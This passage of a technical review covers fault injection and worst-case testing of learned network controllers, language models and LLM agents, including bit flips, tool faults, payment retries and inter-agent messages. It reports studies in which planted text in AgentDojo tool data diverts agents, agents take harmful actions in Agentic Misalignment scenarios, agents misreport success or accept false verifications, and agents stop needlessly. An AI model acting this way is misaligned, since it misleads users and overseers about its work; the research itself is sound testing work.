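Chen and colleagues also retrained Orca, using the attacker's traces 20 per cent of the time. Orca then used 91.7 per cent of the bandwidth on the adversarial trace, up from 85.5 per cent. It is less clear how much retraining hurt performance under random bandwidth changes. The paper's main results give 94.7 per cent, a loss of only 0.9 points, but its appendix gives 90.8 per cent for the same training mix. On one set of ordinary traces, the queueing delay rose from 14 to 21 milliseconds. When adversarial traces made up 80 per cent of the training, Orca used only 34 per cent of the bandwidth under random changes.

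### Losses that another controller would have avoided

Making a controller perform badly is easy if the network is bad enough. Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2026), in *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, instead search for conditions under which another controller would have done much better. Their tool, ReGuard, maximises the regret

R(e) = J(best reference, e) − J(learned controller, e)

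where e is a sequence of network conditions and J is the performance score. If the network fails completely, both scores are low and the regret is small. Operators can also restrict the search, for example by capping the packet loss.

The experiments covered three learned controllers. For Sage, which controls network congestion, the search varied bandwidth, packet loss and delay. For Park, which assigns jobs to servers, it varied the size and timing of the jobs. For Pensieve, which chooses the quality of streamed video, it varied the bandwidth.

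| Controller | Reference | Average gap on ordinary traces | Average gap in the scenarios found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sage | Best of BBR, Cubic and NewReno | 1.7% | 63.8% |
| Park | Best of three simple rules | 0.3% | 43.5% |
| Pensieve | Best choice for the next few pieces of video | 1.09 (logarithm) | 4.84 (logarithm) |

In one scenario with high bandwidth and occasional packet loss, Sage sent 94 per cent less data than BBR because it slowed down sharply after each loss. When many small jobs followed a few large ones, Park sent 97 per cent of the small jobs to slow servers while fast ones were idle.

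The learned controllers did far worse than the references, but the search was designed to find such cases and didn't look for conditions in which BBR fails and Sage succeeds. The reference is also the best of several controllers, chosen afterwards for each scenario, a choice no operator could make in advance. For Pensieve, the reference calculates the best choices from the actual bandwidth over the next few pieces of video, which a real controller can't know, so some of the gap is unavoidable. The results therefore don't contradict CCLab, which attacked learned and conventional controllers in the same way. A learned controller can have a milder worst case than conventional controllers and still make mistakes that one of them would avoid.

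ReGuard then turns the failures it finds into simple rules. If the controller's readings match a risky pattern, a rule makes the action a little more cautious or more aggressive, or excludes some choices. Otherwise the controller acts as before. The first set of rules removed 79 to 85 per cent of the gap in the worst scenarios and slightly improved performance on ordinary traces. By contrast, retraining Sage on difficult scenarios made its gap on ordinary traces up to 15 times as large.

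Hè and colleagues repeated the search against the protected controllers, each time learning a new set of rules from all the failures found so far. After three rounds, the gap the search could find had fallen to 3.8 per cent for Sage and 2.4 per cent for Park. (Park's starting gap in this experiment was 33.5 per cent, not 43.5.) Searching again is a much stronger test than replaying the old failures, but a small gap may mean that the search has become less effective. The paper proves that the search comes close to the true worst case only if the search program is close to optimal, which nobody can check directly.

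With the rules, Sage used 48 to 50 per cent of the 10 milliseconds it has for each decision, up from 41 per cent without them. The rules rely on the same readings as the controller, so a stale or false reading could trigger the wrong rule. The experiments did not test this, because they changed the network and the workload but did not corrupt the readings.

### Rejecting uncertain predictions

Another kind of protection checks whether the model is likely to be right before the system uses its prediction. In the framework that Gohil and colleagues propose, an estimator measures the uncertainty of each prediction. If it exceeds a threshold, the system ignores the model and uses a fallback. They tried this on three tasks:

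| Task | Time available | Preferred estimator | Fallback | Cost of the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designing a new server | Minutes | Bayesian neural network | Detailed simulation, or dropping the design | Hours for each simulation |
| Managing a cluster | Milliseconds | Conformal prediction | Processor-use rule | Computing the rule alongside every prediction |
| Admitting storage requests | Microseconds | Distance from the training data | Sending the request to two drives | Duplicate requests |

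In the server task, models predict how much memory bandwidth a server will use. Six ordinary models had average errors of 6.6 to 8.5 per cent on the four types of server in their training data, but 56 to 94 per cent on a fifth type. A Bayesian neural network has a range of possible values for each weight, so running it repeatedly gives a spread of predictions. A wide spread means high uncertainty. The spread was 1.2 gigabytes per second on familiar servers and 15.6 on the fifth type, where the network's error was 47.7 per cent. It stayed low for two other unfamiliar servers that resembled the training data. The method can distinguish new but similar hardware from very different hardware, although the test included only one very different server.

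The cluster task used Sinan, a learned controller that allocates processor time to the parts of an application. Its training data covered up to 150 users. Within that range, Sinan almost never missed its latency target, but it missed 5 per cent of the time at 200 users and over 22 per cent at 450. More users meant more posts on each page, so every request took longer than Sinan had been trained to predict.

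Conformal prediction estimates the uncertainty from the model's past errors. It weights 3,850 stored examples by their similarity to the new input and finds the value that 90 per cent of the weighted errors fall below. If the uncertainty is more than 15 per cent of the predicted latency, the rule takes over. This reduced Sinan's misses by 2 to 11 per cent (apparently percentage points) with similar processor use. The method's guarantee assumes that new data resemble the stored examples. This stops being true when load leaves the training range, so the measured improvement is better evidence for the method than the guarantee is.

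A Bayesian network did even better, with a reduction of 4 to 16 per cent, but it would have replaced Sinan's model, which Gohil and colleagues had assumed could not change. The Bayesian network was also far too slow for storage, where a request takes about 100 microseconds, because it needed 238 microseconds just to make its prediction. Conformal prediction needed about 500 microseconds with 1,000 stored examples. With 100 examples it was faster, but it rejected 99.84 per cent of the predictions. Measuring the distance from the centre of the training data took only 7 microseconds.

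No single estimator was best for every task, because the tasks differ in how much time they allow and whether engineers can change the model. Distance between two lists of numbers is the fastest measure, but it has no natural unit, so a tolerable limit is harder to choose than it is for an error in milliseconds. Gohil and colleagues set the limit at a distance that covers 90 per cent of the training data, so about one in ten inputs would trigger the fallback even if nothing had changed.

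The fallback uses more resources the more often the system switches to it. In the storage task, two ways of measuring distance cut the slowest response times (the 99.9th percentile) by 56 and 57 per cent. One sent 5.2 per cent of requests to both drives and the other sent 17.3 per cent, so the first is the better choice. Duplicate requests also add load, possibly when the drives are already busy. For the cluster, a more cautious rule missed the fewest latency targets of all the methods but allocated up to three times as much processor capacity.

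### Faults and unusual workloads

When an autoscaler receives a reading of 3,000 requests a second, the cause may be a real spike or a faulty counter. It should add servers if the spike is real and keep the current number if the counter is faulty. Testers should produce the same reading both ways, once by sending the requests and once by overwriting the metric. Real requests also raise processor use, network traffic and queue lengths, so a good controller can check the request rate against these other readings. If it can't tell the two cases apart, adding servers is usually the less harmful mistake.

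An uncertainty estimator doesn't solve this problem. It may reject both readings as unfamiliar, and it will probably accept a stale one. In the example of the night-time freeze, 25 per cent processor use is ordinary, so the value would not look suspicious. Even if the system switched to its fallback rule, that rule would read the same frozen metric and remove the same servers. Checking the age of the reading would catch the fault.

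When a fault and an unusual workload occur together, testers can run all four combinations to find out which caused the damage. Suppose 0.1 per cent of requests are late in a normal run, 4 per cent with a load spike, 1 per cent with stale metrics, and 12 per cent with both. If the two effects added up, the last figure would be 4.9 per cent. The other 7.1 points arise because the metrics are stale during the spike, when the controller depends on them most. A team that ran only the last combination might blame the stale metrics for all 12 per cent.

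### When a worst case says little about ordinary traffic

Chen and colleagues also tried random errors in the minimum round-trip time, apparently of up to 50 per cent, and these did less harm than errors chosen by an attacker. Random errors reduced Vegas's bandwidth use by 0.9 points, compared with 10.6 for the attacker's errors. They increased Orca's bandwidth use by 2.4 points. They reduced BBR's by 8.9 points, so BBR's sensitivity to these errors would matter even without an attacker.

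The limits on the attacker determine how realistic the worst case is. In CCLab's first bandwidth tests the attacker had no limits, and the bandwidth jumped between 1 and 96 megabits per second from one step to the next. Chen and colleagues then limited the average change between steps to 48 megabits per second. This limit is still very loose, since two values drawn at random from the same range differ by only about 32 on average. Depending on the period over which the attacker has to meet the average, it could still move the bandwidth across the whole range at every other step. Few real links behave like that, so the losses in the table are more useful for comparing controllers than for predicting their performance in service.

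Testers can check whether a worst case matters by looking for similar conditions in recorded traffic. They can also shift the disturbance by a second or change its size by 10 per cent. If the loss disappears, the failure depends on a coincidence that may never occur, but if the loss remains, many similar conditions probably cause it too. Sage appears to have this broader weakness, because even random scenarios produced an average gap of 40.7 per cent, although these too ranged far beyond ordinary traffic.

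How often the conditions occur also matters. If Sage met its worst scenarios for one hour in every 1,000, its average gap would rise only from 1.7 to about 1.8 per cent. That is negligible for overnight backups, but a service that has to respond every hour of the year would perform very poorly for almost nine hours. If outsiders can influence its traffic, they may be able to cause those hours deliberately.

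## Language models and the agents built on them

An agent built on a language model needs two separate fault-injection campaigns. One injects faults into the hardware that runs the model, such as a flipped bit in a weight. The other leaves the model intact and injects faults into the tools, services and messages the agent depends on. A team can remove a defective GPU, but it usually can't repair someone else's payment service, so its agent has to handle that service's failures.

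### How one wrong token affects the rest

A language model first processes the whole prompt and produces one token. It then produces the other tokens one at a time, each from the previous token and the key-value cache, a stored record of the earlier text. An error can therefore outlast the hardware fault that caused it. If a flipped bit changes one token, the wrong token becomes part of the input for every later one. A flip can also corrupt the cache without changing the current token, and the damage may then appear several tokens later.

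Suppose a model is working out how many lamps are left in a shop that had 12 boxes of 8 and sold 20 lamps. It should write 12 × 8 = 96, then 96 − 20 = 76. If a bit flip changes "96" to "98", the model will probably continue with 98 − 20 = 78. The second step is correct arithmetic on a wrong number, so it contains no sign of a fault. If the flip changes "the" to "a" instead, the answer will probably still be 76.

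In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang and colleagues measured such effects with LLMFI, an injector that lets testers choose the stage at which a fault occurs. They tested Phi-3.5-mini, DeepSeek LLM 7B and Gemma 7B (3.8 to 8.5 billion weights) on 13 sets of questions. In each run, they flipped one bit at a random place in the network, either in a calculated result or in a stored weight. They injected ten faults per question for each setting. The table shows the three models' average accuracy, in per cent, on BoolQ (yes/no questions) and HumanEval (short programs).

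| When the fault occurs | BoolQ, calculation | BoolQ, weight | HumanEval, calculation | HumanEval, weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 83.7 | 83.7 | 42.4 | 42.4 |
| While the model reads the prompt | 82.8 | 82.1 | 40.2 | 38.2 |
| At the first token | 79.5 | 83.1 | 38.5 | 37.4 |
| At a random later token | 83.7 | 83.7 | 42.0 | 41.9 |

On BoolQ, the first token decides the answer, so a later fault can't change it. A program takes many tokens to generate, so a damaged weight has more chances to cause harm than a brief calculation error. The small HumanEval losses in the last row may understate the risk, because the tests allowed up to 512 tokens and some faults may have occurred after a short program had ended.

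The effect of a fault also depends on the token at which it occurs. For one mathematics problem, Huang and colleagues injected 100 faults at every fourth token from the 4th to the 64th. The model almost always got the right answer, but faults at two of these positions reduced accuracy by up to 10 per cent. They suggest that the tokens where faults do more harm contain numbers or mark a new step in the reasoning.

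### Which bits and layers matter

The models stored their numbers in FP16, and the highest exponent bit was the most dangerous, as in the earlier example of a flipped weight. Flipping that bit in Phi's calculations reduced its accuracy on BoolQ from 84.0 per cent without faults to 62.8 per cent. If flips in the other 15 bits did no harm, a random flip would reduce accuracy by 21.2/16, or about 1.3 points on average. Random flips at the same stage did reduce accuracy by about that much, so the highest exponent bit probably accounts for nearly all of the loss.

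With flips in the other bits, accuracy ranged from 80.5 to 92.9 per cent. The upper figure is well above the fault-free accuracy, so this experiment may have used fewer questions than the main one, or different ones.

Each model is a stack of about 30 similar blocks. Calculation errors did the most damage in the last three or four, where few later calculations remain to dilute them, but the difference was small. On a set of science questions, Phi's accuracy was between 81.3 and 82.2 per cent with flips in any of the first 29 blocks, and about 80.3 per cent with flips in the last three.

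The position within a block mattered more. The layer that compresses a long list of values into a shorter one was the most vulnerable. Flips in that layer of the last block cut accuracy on BoolQ to 72–77 per cent, depending on the model. The layer that expands the list was the least vulnerable, probably because it spreads an error over many values.

As a defence, Huang and colleagues propose generating the first token twice and comparing the results. This detected 82 per cent of the harmful calculation faults and increased the time to the first token by only 3.4 per cent. The check could miss a damaged weight that produces the same wrong token both times. It also requires a model that always picks the most likely token, because a model that picks at random can produce two different tokens without any fault.

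### Hardware faults in a working agent

Unlike a model that gives one answer, an agent can notice a mistake and correct it in a later step. Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, tested whether agents do this. They flipped two random bits in one random weight and left the damage in place for the whole run. They did 6,814 runs on 218 tasks, and more than 4,300 of the runs contained a fault.

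The tasks came from three benchmarks. In HomeBench, a model must control devices in a home in a single turn. In AgentDojo, an agent can call tools over several turns, and text planted in the tools' data is meant to divert it to another task. Agentic Misalignment tests whether a model takes harmful actions in workplace scenarios. The table shows the results for AgentDojo, the only benchmark of the three in which an agent could recover from an earlier mistake.

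| Model | Token storms | Malformed tool calls | Recovery after a malformed call | User tasks completed without and with faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 11.3% | 11.0% | 24.4% | 56.0%, 52.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1.3% | 61.4% | 25.9% | 51.0%, 57.0% |
| Granite4.1-30B | 4.8% | 2.3% | 3.3% | 32.0%, 28.4% |

In a token storm, the model repeats one token until it reaches its output limit. No agent recovered from a token storm, because the benchmark ends a run when a turn contains no valid action. After a malformed tool call, some agents detected that nothing had changed and retried, while others compared the call with the tool's description and corrected it.

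The paper's table gives the 61.4 per cent figure as a share of runs, but the text gives it as a share of tool calls. If it were a share of runs, and only 25.9 per cent of those runs succeeded, at most 54.5 per cent of all runs could have succeeded. The reported success rate is 57.0 per cent, so the figure is more likely a share of tool calls. The paper gives no matching rate for fault-free runs, so it is hard to know how many of these malformed calls the faults caused.

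Faults also made agents generate more tokens. On HomeBench, Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy fell only from 75.6 to 71.4 per cent, but its average output rose from 1,656 to 2,505 tokens. Across the three benchmarks, runs with token storms accounted for 96 per cent of the extra tokens. Stopping the model after, say, 50 identical tokens would probably prevent most of this extra output, but the task would still be incomplete.

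With a few faults, the agent still wrote fluently but made mistakes. It might send a valid command with the wrong number, or report a problem to the wrong person. Checks on the format of a tool call can't detect these errors.

On average, random faults hardly changed how often the planted text in AgentDojo diverted an agent. But when Rubey and colleagues repeated all the AgentDojo tasks with one fault that had led Qwen3.6-27B to follow the planted text, the attacks' success rate rose from 31 to 43 per cent overall, and from 57 to 92 per cent in the tasks that used the messaging service Slack. The agent completed 58 per cent of its users' tasks with the fault and 56 per cent without it, so an operator who watched only task completion would have missed the change. The researchers chose this fault because it had already caused a failure, so the result does not show how common such faults are.

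Evidence that faults make a model choose harmful actions more often is weaker. In Agentic Misalignment, Qwen3.6-27B's rate of harmful actions rose from 33.3 per cent without faults to 42.2 per cent with them, but the other two models' rates fell slightly. Qwen's percentages are consistent with 54 fault-free and 90 faulted runs, and if those were the sample sizes, chance could easily explain the rise.

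Rubey and colleagues do not break their results down by layer or bit. In the LLMFI study, Phi's average accuracy was 64.0 per cent after one bit flip in a weight and 61.9 per cent after two in the same weight. Memory that corrects single-bit errors often detects double-bit ones, so on some hardware the program would stop instead of continuing with the damaged weight. Field data from large clusters point to defective chips that repeatedly corrupt certain calculations, so a campaign for a data centre should also test the effects of such errors.

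### Faults in the tools an agent calls

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way for agents to call software tools. Iannillo and colleagues built MCP-Injector, a program that sits between an agent and its tools. It passes calls on to the real tools, but it can alter a reply, delay it, replace it with an error message or withhold it. Neither the agent nor the tools need any changes.

To make the mix of faults realistic, the researchers used a language model to classify 57,240 discussions from the public code repositories of 1,774 tool servers. Two people checked a sample of 117. In the resulting mix, 71 per cent of the faults are error messages, 19 per cent are wrong or malformed data, and 10 per cent are delays or missing replies. About 91 per cent are permanent. The true share of permanent faults is probably lower, because people rarely report problems that disappear by themselves.

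One experiment ran 25 tasks three times each with every combination of two models, three agent programs and three fault conditions, for a total of 1,350 runs. The conditions were no injector, an injector that changed nothing, and an injector that introduced faults. The idle injector made no significant difference to the scores. With faults, the average task score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10.

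This fall is a poor measure of how well agents recover, because recovery was usually impossible. In most faulted runs, the injector selected a permanent fault at the first tool call and applied it to every later call to every tool. An agent that received "access denied" from one tool could not get the data from another. The score therefore depended largely on how well the model could answer from memory. The fall was 19 per cent for converting units and 97 per cent for a task that needed current data about video games.

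The scoring also gave little credit for sensible behaviour. One agent told its user that a map search was unavailable and offered to try another approach, but it scored 0 on every measure. That may be the best response to a permanent fault, but agents usually behaved as if the fault were temporary and retried with small changes to the call, up to 12 times in a row.

The two models were OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B. The larger has about six times as many weights but retained no larger share of its fault-free score under faults. The estimated difference in that share was −0.01, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.39 to 0.37. If the smaller model keeps 40 per cent of its score, the larger could plausibly keep anywhere from almost none to nearly 80 per cent of its own.

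Comparing two models from one family can show that more weights don't guarantee more resilience, but not how resilience changes with size in general, because training, context length and tool-calling skill also differ between model families. Both models in this experiment were limited to 16,000 tokens of context, and the larger one wrote longer outputs, which may have offset any advantage from its size. Every tool also had permanent faults, which gave the larger model little chance to use any extra skill. A better test of scale would use several sizes from several families, and faults that a capable agent can overcome.

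The choice of agent program may matter more, but the evidence is weak. Agents built with LangChain, a widely used toolkit, lost the least. The largest loss was 0.93 points greater, but that program also made more tool calls and so encountered more faults (8.6 per run compared with 2.3).

### Checking the result instead of the agent's account

An agent may report success after failing, or failure after finishing the job. *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) therefore checks what the agent actually changed. Each agent works in its own isolated installation of GitLab, a service for managing software projects. It must read some files, look at the existing issues, create one new issue, write a report and verify the result. The prompt supplies the text of the issue and the report, so the task tests whether the agent carries out instructions rather than how well it writes.

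A checking program reads the files and issues afterwards. It scores the final state separately from full success, which also requires the reads, a genuine verification and a correctly formatted final message. In the main experiment, GPT-4.1 reached the correct state in 134 of 202 runs with neutral feedback, but it fully succeeded in only 67 of the 200 runs with a known result. Without a fault, it reached the correct state in all 32 runs but fully succeeded in only 17. Testers who looked only at faulted runs could have blamed the faults for steps that the model often skips anyway.

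One fault returned a message that the agent's work had passed verification, although none had taken place. In an earlier experiment with GPT-4o mini, the files were correct in all 24 runs with this fault, but only one run met the full requirements. When the agent received a neutral request to take one more turn if its evidence was missing, 23 runs met them. The correct files were partly luck, because an agent that accepts a false confirmation would also accept it when the files are wrong.

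The main experiment compared new advice about unfinished steps with a neutral reminder. Its 1,944 planned runs also included an older kind of advice. For GPT-4o mini, the new advice lowered the rate of full success by 8.3 percentage points. In all 20 cases where only the neutral reminder led to success, GitLab's interface had returned an instruction to wait one or five seconds before trying again. The advised agents stopped and correctly reported that the task was incomplete, but a short wait would probably have been enough. The advice included the instruction "If any required step remains blocked, report incomplete", which may have caused them to stop, although Gupta couldn't isolate its effect.

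Later runs used a revised recovery procedure on familiar tasks. GPT-4o mini reached the correct state in 67 of 96 runs with automatic recovery alone and in 82 with added information and advice. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 completed every recoverable case with a known result, with or without advice, so these tests are too easy to show which of the two is more resilient. Advice can still harm a newer model. In a separate experiment, GPT-6.1 Sol failed with the earlier advice in 17 cases where it succeeded with the neutral reminder, and in no case did it succeed only with the advice.

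Gupta has not released the code or the full records, and no person checked the automatic labels. A second checking program matched all 1,879 known results of the main experiment, but it used the same saved observations, so it could not detect an error in collecting them.

### A payment that succeeds without a confirmation

Suppose an agent has to pay an £80 invoice. It sends the request, the payment service charges the account, and the connection fails before the confirmation arrives. The agent receives only a timeout, which it would also receive if the request had never reached the service. The right action depends on which of these happened.

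| What happened | Total paid if the agent pays again | Total paid if the agent assumes success |
|---|---|---|
| The service charged £80 and the confirmation was lost | £160 | £80 |
| The request was lost | £80 | Nothing |

A campaign should include both lost replies and lost requests. To simulate a lost reply, a proxy forwards the request, waits until a test payment service has recorded the payment, and then drops the reply. To simulate a lost request, the proxy drops the request itself. In both cases, the correct final state is exactly one payment. If testers inject only lost requests, an agent that always pays again when it gets no reply will pass.

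The usual protection against a double payment is a unique key for each intended action. The agent's software creates the key before the first attempt and sends the same key with every retry. The service stores the key and does not charge the account twice for the same key. This makes the request idempotent, meaning that repeating it has no further effect. The protection fails if the model generates a new key for each attempt or if the service ignores keys.

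A key prevents the second payment but doesn't show whether the first one succeeded. To recover from a crash after sending the request, the agent also needs a record, written beforehand, of what it was about to do. After restarting, it can use that record to check whether the service has a payment with that key.

Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested these protections separately. The actions, all in a local test database, were adding an alert, updating a support ticket and changing a case's status. In one set of trials, the database carried out the action but its response came late or not at all. The table shows the results on Linux, with 100 trials per version.

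| Version of the agent's software | Repeated the action | Could not tell what had happened | Eventually succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three simple versions, each without keys or lasting records of its actions | 66 | 100 | 0 |
| Keys and records, but no check with the database afterwards | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Keys, records and a check with the database | 0 | 0 | 100 |

In 34 of the 100 trials, the action was to change a case from one status to another, and the simple versions could not repeat it. After the first change, the case no longer had the required starting status, so the database rejected the second request. A payment service could offer similar protection by accepting "pay invoice 1041 if it is unpaid" instead of "pay £80".

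On Windows, the full version added about 0.09 seconds to the median action and 1.3 seconds at the 95th percentile. This delay would probably be acceptable for an agent that already waits several seconds for each model reply. The full version also did not mark an action as complete without stored evidence. When Xu made the evidence storage fail, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved. Designers have to decide in advance whether their agent should stop or continue in that situation.

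These results show what each mechanism does, but not how often such failures happen in service. Xu built the agent's software, the database and the checker, and the study has not been peer reviewed. The trials also replayed 96 recorded model responses, so no live model responded to a timeout. A team testing a real agent should pass the timeout to its model and let the model respond.

### Lost and incomplete messages between agents

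Some systems divide a task among agents that send each other messages in ordinary language. Suppose a research agent writes, "Supplier A costs £900 but failed the security check", and only "Supplier A costs £900" arrives. The message is still a valid sentence, so the next agent may choose Supplier A without noticing that anything is missing.

In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) injected faults into messages between agents. Their study covered more than 29,000 runs across 100 tasks, three model configurations and three ways of connecting the agents. The fault reached its intended message in 15,882 runs, and 80.2 per cent of those runs failed. The other scheduled faults never took effect, for instance because a run ended before the message was due.

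Of the 8,335 failures with complete detection records, 20.7 per cent gave no immediate sign of trouble. For messages with missing content, the share was 76.2 per cent. A campaign that only delays or drops messages would miss most of these silent failures.

How the agents were connected made a large difference. Under faults, systems with a flat layout completed 53.0 per cent of their tasks, compared with 3.3 per cent for agents in a chain and 3.2 per cent for a hierarchy. The advantage came almost entirely from faults in messages that carry evidence to the agent that checks the work or makes the decision. When such a message was lost, the flat layout's success rate was about 66 percentage points higher than the others'. When an earlier request or observation was lost, the layouts differed by less than 0.7 points.

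Zhou and colleagues attribute this mainly to a second route by which the evidence could still reach the agent that needed it. Switching to the flat layout rescued between 19 and 27 per cent of the failed cases, while changing the model rescued less than 5 per cent. But the evidence could not be recovered when the same fault affected every route, just as extra cameras don't help a car in fog.

The failure rates depend on which messages the researchers chose to disturb, so they don't predict how often such a system will fail in service. But they are a good reason for designers to send important evidence by two independent routes, and for testers to disturb each kind of message separately.

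### Designing a campaign for an agent

The following rules apply these results to an agent that pays invoices.

- Verify the final state with a program that the agent can't influence. It should count the payments for each invoice and confirm that nothing else changed. An account balance alone could hide one double payment and one missing payment of the same size.
- Vary how long each fault lasts. The payment service could fail for one call, for five seconds, or until the end of the run. The right responses are to retry safely, to wait, and to stop and tell the user. MCP-Injector's results show little about the first two, because only 9 of its 1,905 injected faults were temporary or intermittent.
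- Include replies that are wrong but plausible, such as last month's invoice, two swapped digits in an amount or a list with one row missing. In some runs, leave a correct copy in another place that the agent can check. If no other source exists, even a perfect agent can't detect the error, and the run tests only the safeguards around it.
- Repeat every run. If an agent pays twice in 5 per cent of runs with a certain fault, three runs have only a 14 per cent chance of showing it. It takes 59 runs to have a 95 per cent chance.
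- Record the exact version of the model and of the agent's software. A name such as "deepseek-v4-1-flash", which Xu recorded, may not identify a fixed version, whereas "GPT-4o mini, 2024-07-18" does. The software matters because its default settings can change the result. In the MCP-Injector study, LangChain stopped after 25 steps, while the other two programs allowed 40 rounds or turns.

The model versions also show how far the published results apply to current systems.

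| Study | Models | Released |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Phi-3.5-mini, DeepSeek LLM 7B, Gemma 7B | November 2023 to mid-2024 |
| Rubey and colleagues | Qwen3.6-27B, Qwen3.8-27B, Granite4.1-30B | April to August 2026 |
| Iannillo and colleagues | gpt-oss-20B, gpt-oss-120B | August 2025 |
| Gupta, main experiment | GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 | July 2024 to April 2025 |
| Gupta, later experiments | GPT-4o mini, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-4o mini in July 2024, the others in 2026 |

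GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, both current commercial models in November 2026, completed recoverable tasks on which GPT-4o mini often failed. Recovery rates from older models therefore don't reliably predict what a new agent will do after an error message. When a payment confirmation is lost, however, a better model receives the same timeout and still can't tell from it whether the payment went through.
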